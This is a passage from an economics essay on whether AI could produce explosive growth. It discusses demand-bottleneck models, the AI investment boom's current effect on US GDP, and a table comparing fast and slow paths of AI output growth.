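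The bet's result won't settle the wider argument. Moll would win if growth were 12 percent in 2033, but that would still contradict his and Imas's claim about double-digit growth. He could win even if AI output doubled every year without delays. If AI accounts for 0.1 percent of output now, the simple sum gives growth of about 8 percent in the year to the end of 2033. With a share of 1 percent, it gives about 37 percent, and Moll would lose. The outcome may therefore depend as much on AI's present share, which nobody knows precisely, as on any of the five assumptions.

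### Who buys the output?

Most growth models assume that people will buy whatever the economy can produce. In the BIS working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation could undermine its own market. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a model in which workers and owners of capital spend different fractions of their income. When AI takes over a task, income moves from workers to owners and into further investment. Demand for consumer goods then grows more slowly than the capacity to produce them. Firms that foresee this expect less profit from automating the next task and eventually stop paying for the innovation it requires.

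The model can produce ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, a permanent but limited increase in growth, or explosive growth. In its demand-bottleneck scenario, growth first rises and then falls below 2 percent as automation stalls. Which scenario occurs depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete. BIS considers all of these uncertain and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

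The delay from a demand bottleneck would remain even if AI could replace every worker. It would probably be strongest then, because wages would provide almost none of the income that consumers spend. When human and AI labour are gross complements, workers keep most of the income and can go on buying. Forecasters therefore shouldn't simply add this delay to the one from strong complementarity, because strong complementarity makes the demand bottleneck milder.

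Growth could continue for a long time despite weak consumer demand. In the industrial analysis, most of the additional output in the early years is machinery, power stations and factories, which investors buy. They will keep buying only if they expect demand for the final products, but that demand could come from the owners of capital.

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. In their model, a firm that replaces workers keeps the whole cost saving, while its rivals bear most of the loss from those workers' reduced spending. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the group, even when all can see demand falling. The results differ because Falk and Tsoukalas model only firms' decisions to automate their own tasks, while the BIS model also includes whether anyone will pay to develop the next round of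 automation. Competition could speed up the use of existing AI while shrinking markets discourage the development of new AI.

Governments and central banks could respond too. In Fornaro and Wolf (2026), *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, lower spending by workers can cause a slump, but expansionary monetary policy can turn it into a boom. The policy has drawbacks because AI also worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, concludes that lost demand could keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, but would shrink the economy only under unrealistically extreme conditions. Lost demand is therefore more plausible as a cause of disappointing growth than as a reason to expect no transition.

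### What the economy shows in late 2026

So far, AI has affected the US economy mainly by raising demand, through data centre construction and a stock market boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate that the construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. It estimates that the construction and the stock market boom, which Furman says matters more, have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

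The AI build-out itself adds little to US GDP because the United States imports most of the equipment. GDP counts what a country produces, so it subtracts imports, and a chip bought from Taiwan raises American investment and imports by the same amount. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter of 2026. World output includes the chips wherever they are made, so US GDP understates the size of the boom.

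Furman's estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, and he describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, he warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. But even if the true effect were twice as large, it would reflect extra spending by investors and consumers, not how much work AI does.

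*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI adoption is growing quickly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It finds small and mixed effects on employment. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), also finds that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains are smaller than those the executives perceive.

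Carollo and colleagues think most of the labour-market transition probably lies ahead. We can't tell from the data how fast it will happen, because the early part of an S-curve is flat whether the later rise is steep or gradual. Suppose AI now accounts for 0.1 percent of output and the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. The table compares a path on which AI output doubles every year with one on which shortages of power and equipment limit its growth to 30 percent a year.

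| Years from now | Economic growth if AI output doubles every year | Economic growth if AI output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 8% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 19% | 3.2% |

For the first two years, the gap in growth between the two paths in the table is smaller than many revisions to official growth figures. Present data therefore can't yet distinguish the paths, although the midpoint of the transition is about ten years away on the first and about thirty on the second. The data do rule out a transition already well under way, since growth would be about 8 percent if AI's share had reached even 5 percent.

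Over the next few years, construction times and AI revenue should be more informative than GDP. If turbine backlogs shorten and revenue keeps doubling as data centres open, physical capital is probably not the main constraint. If data centres remain unfinished for lack of power, the second path becomes more likely, even if AI keeps improving. Data centres that have enough power but sit idle would suggest slow adoption or weak demand.
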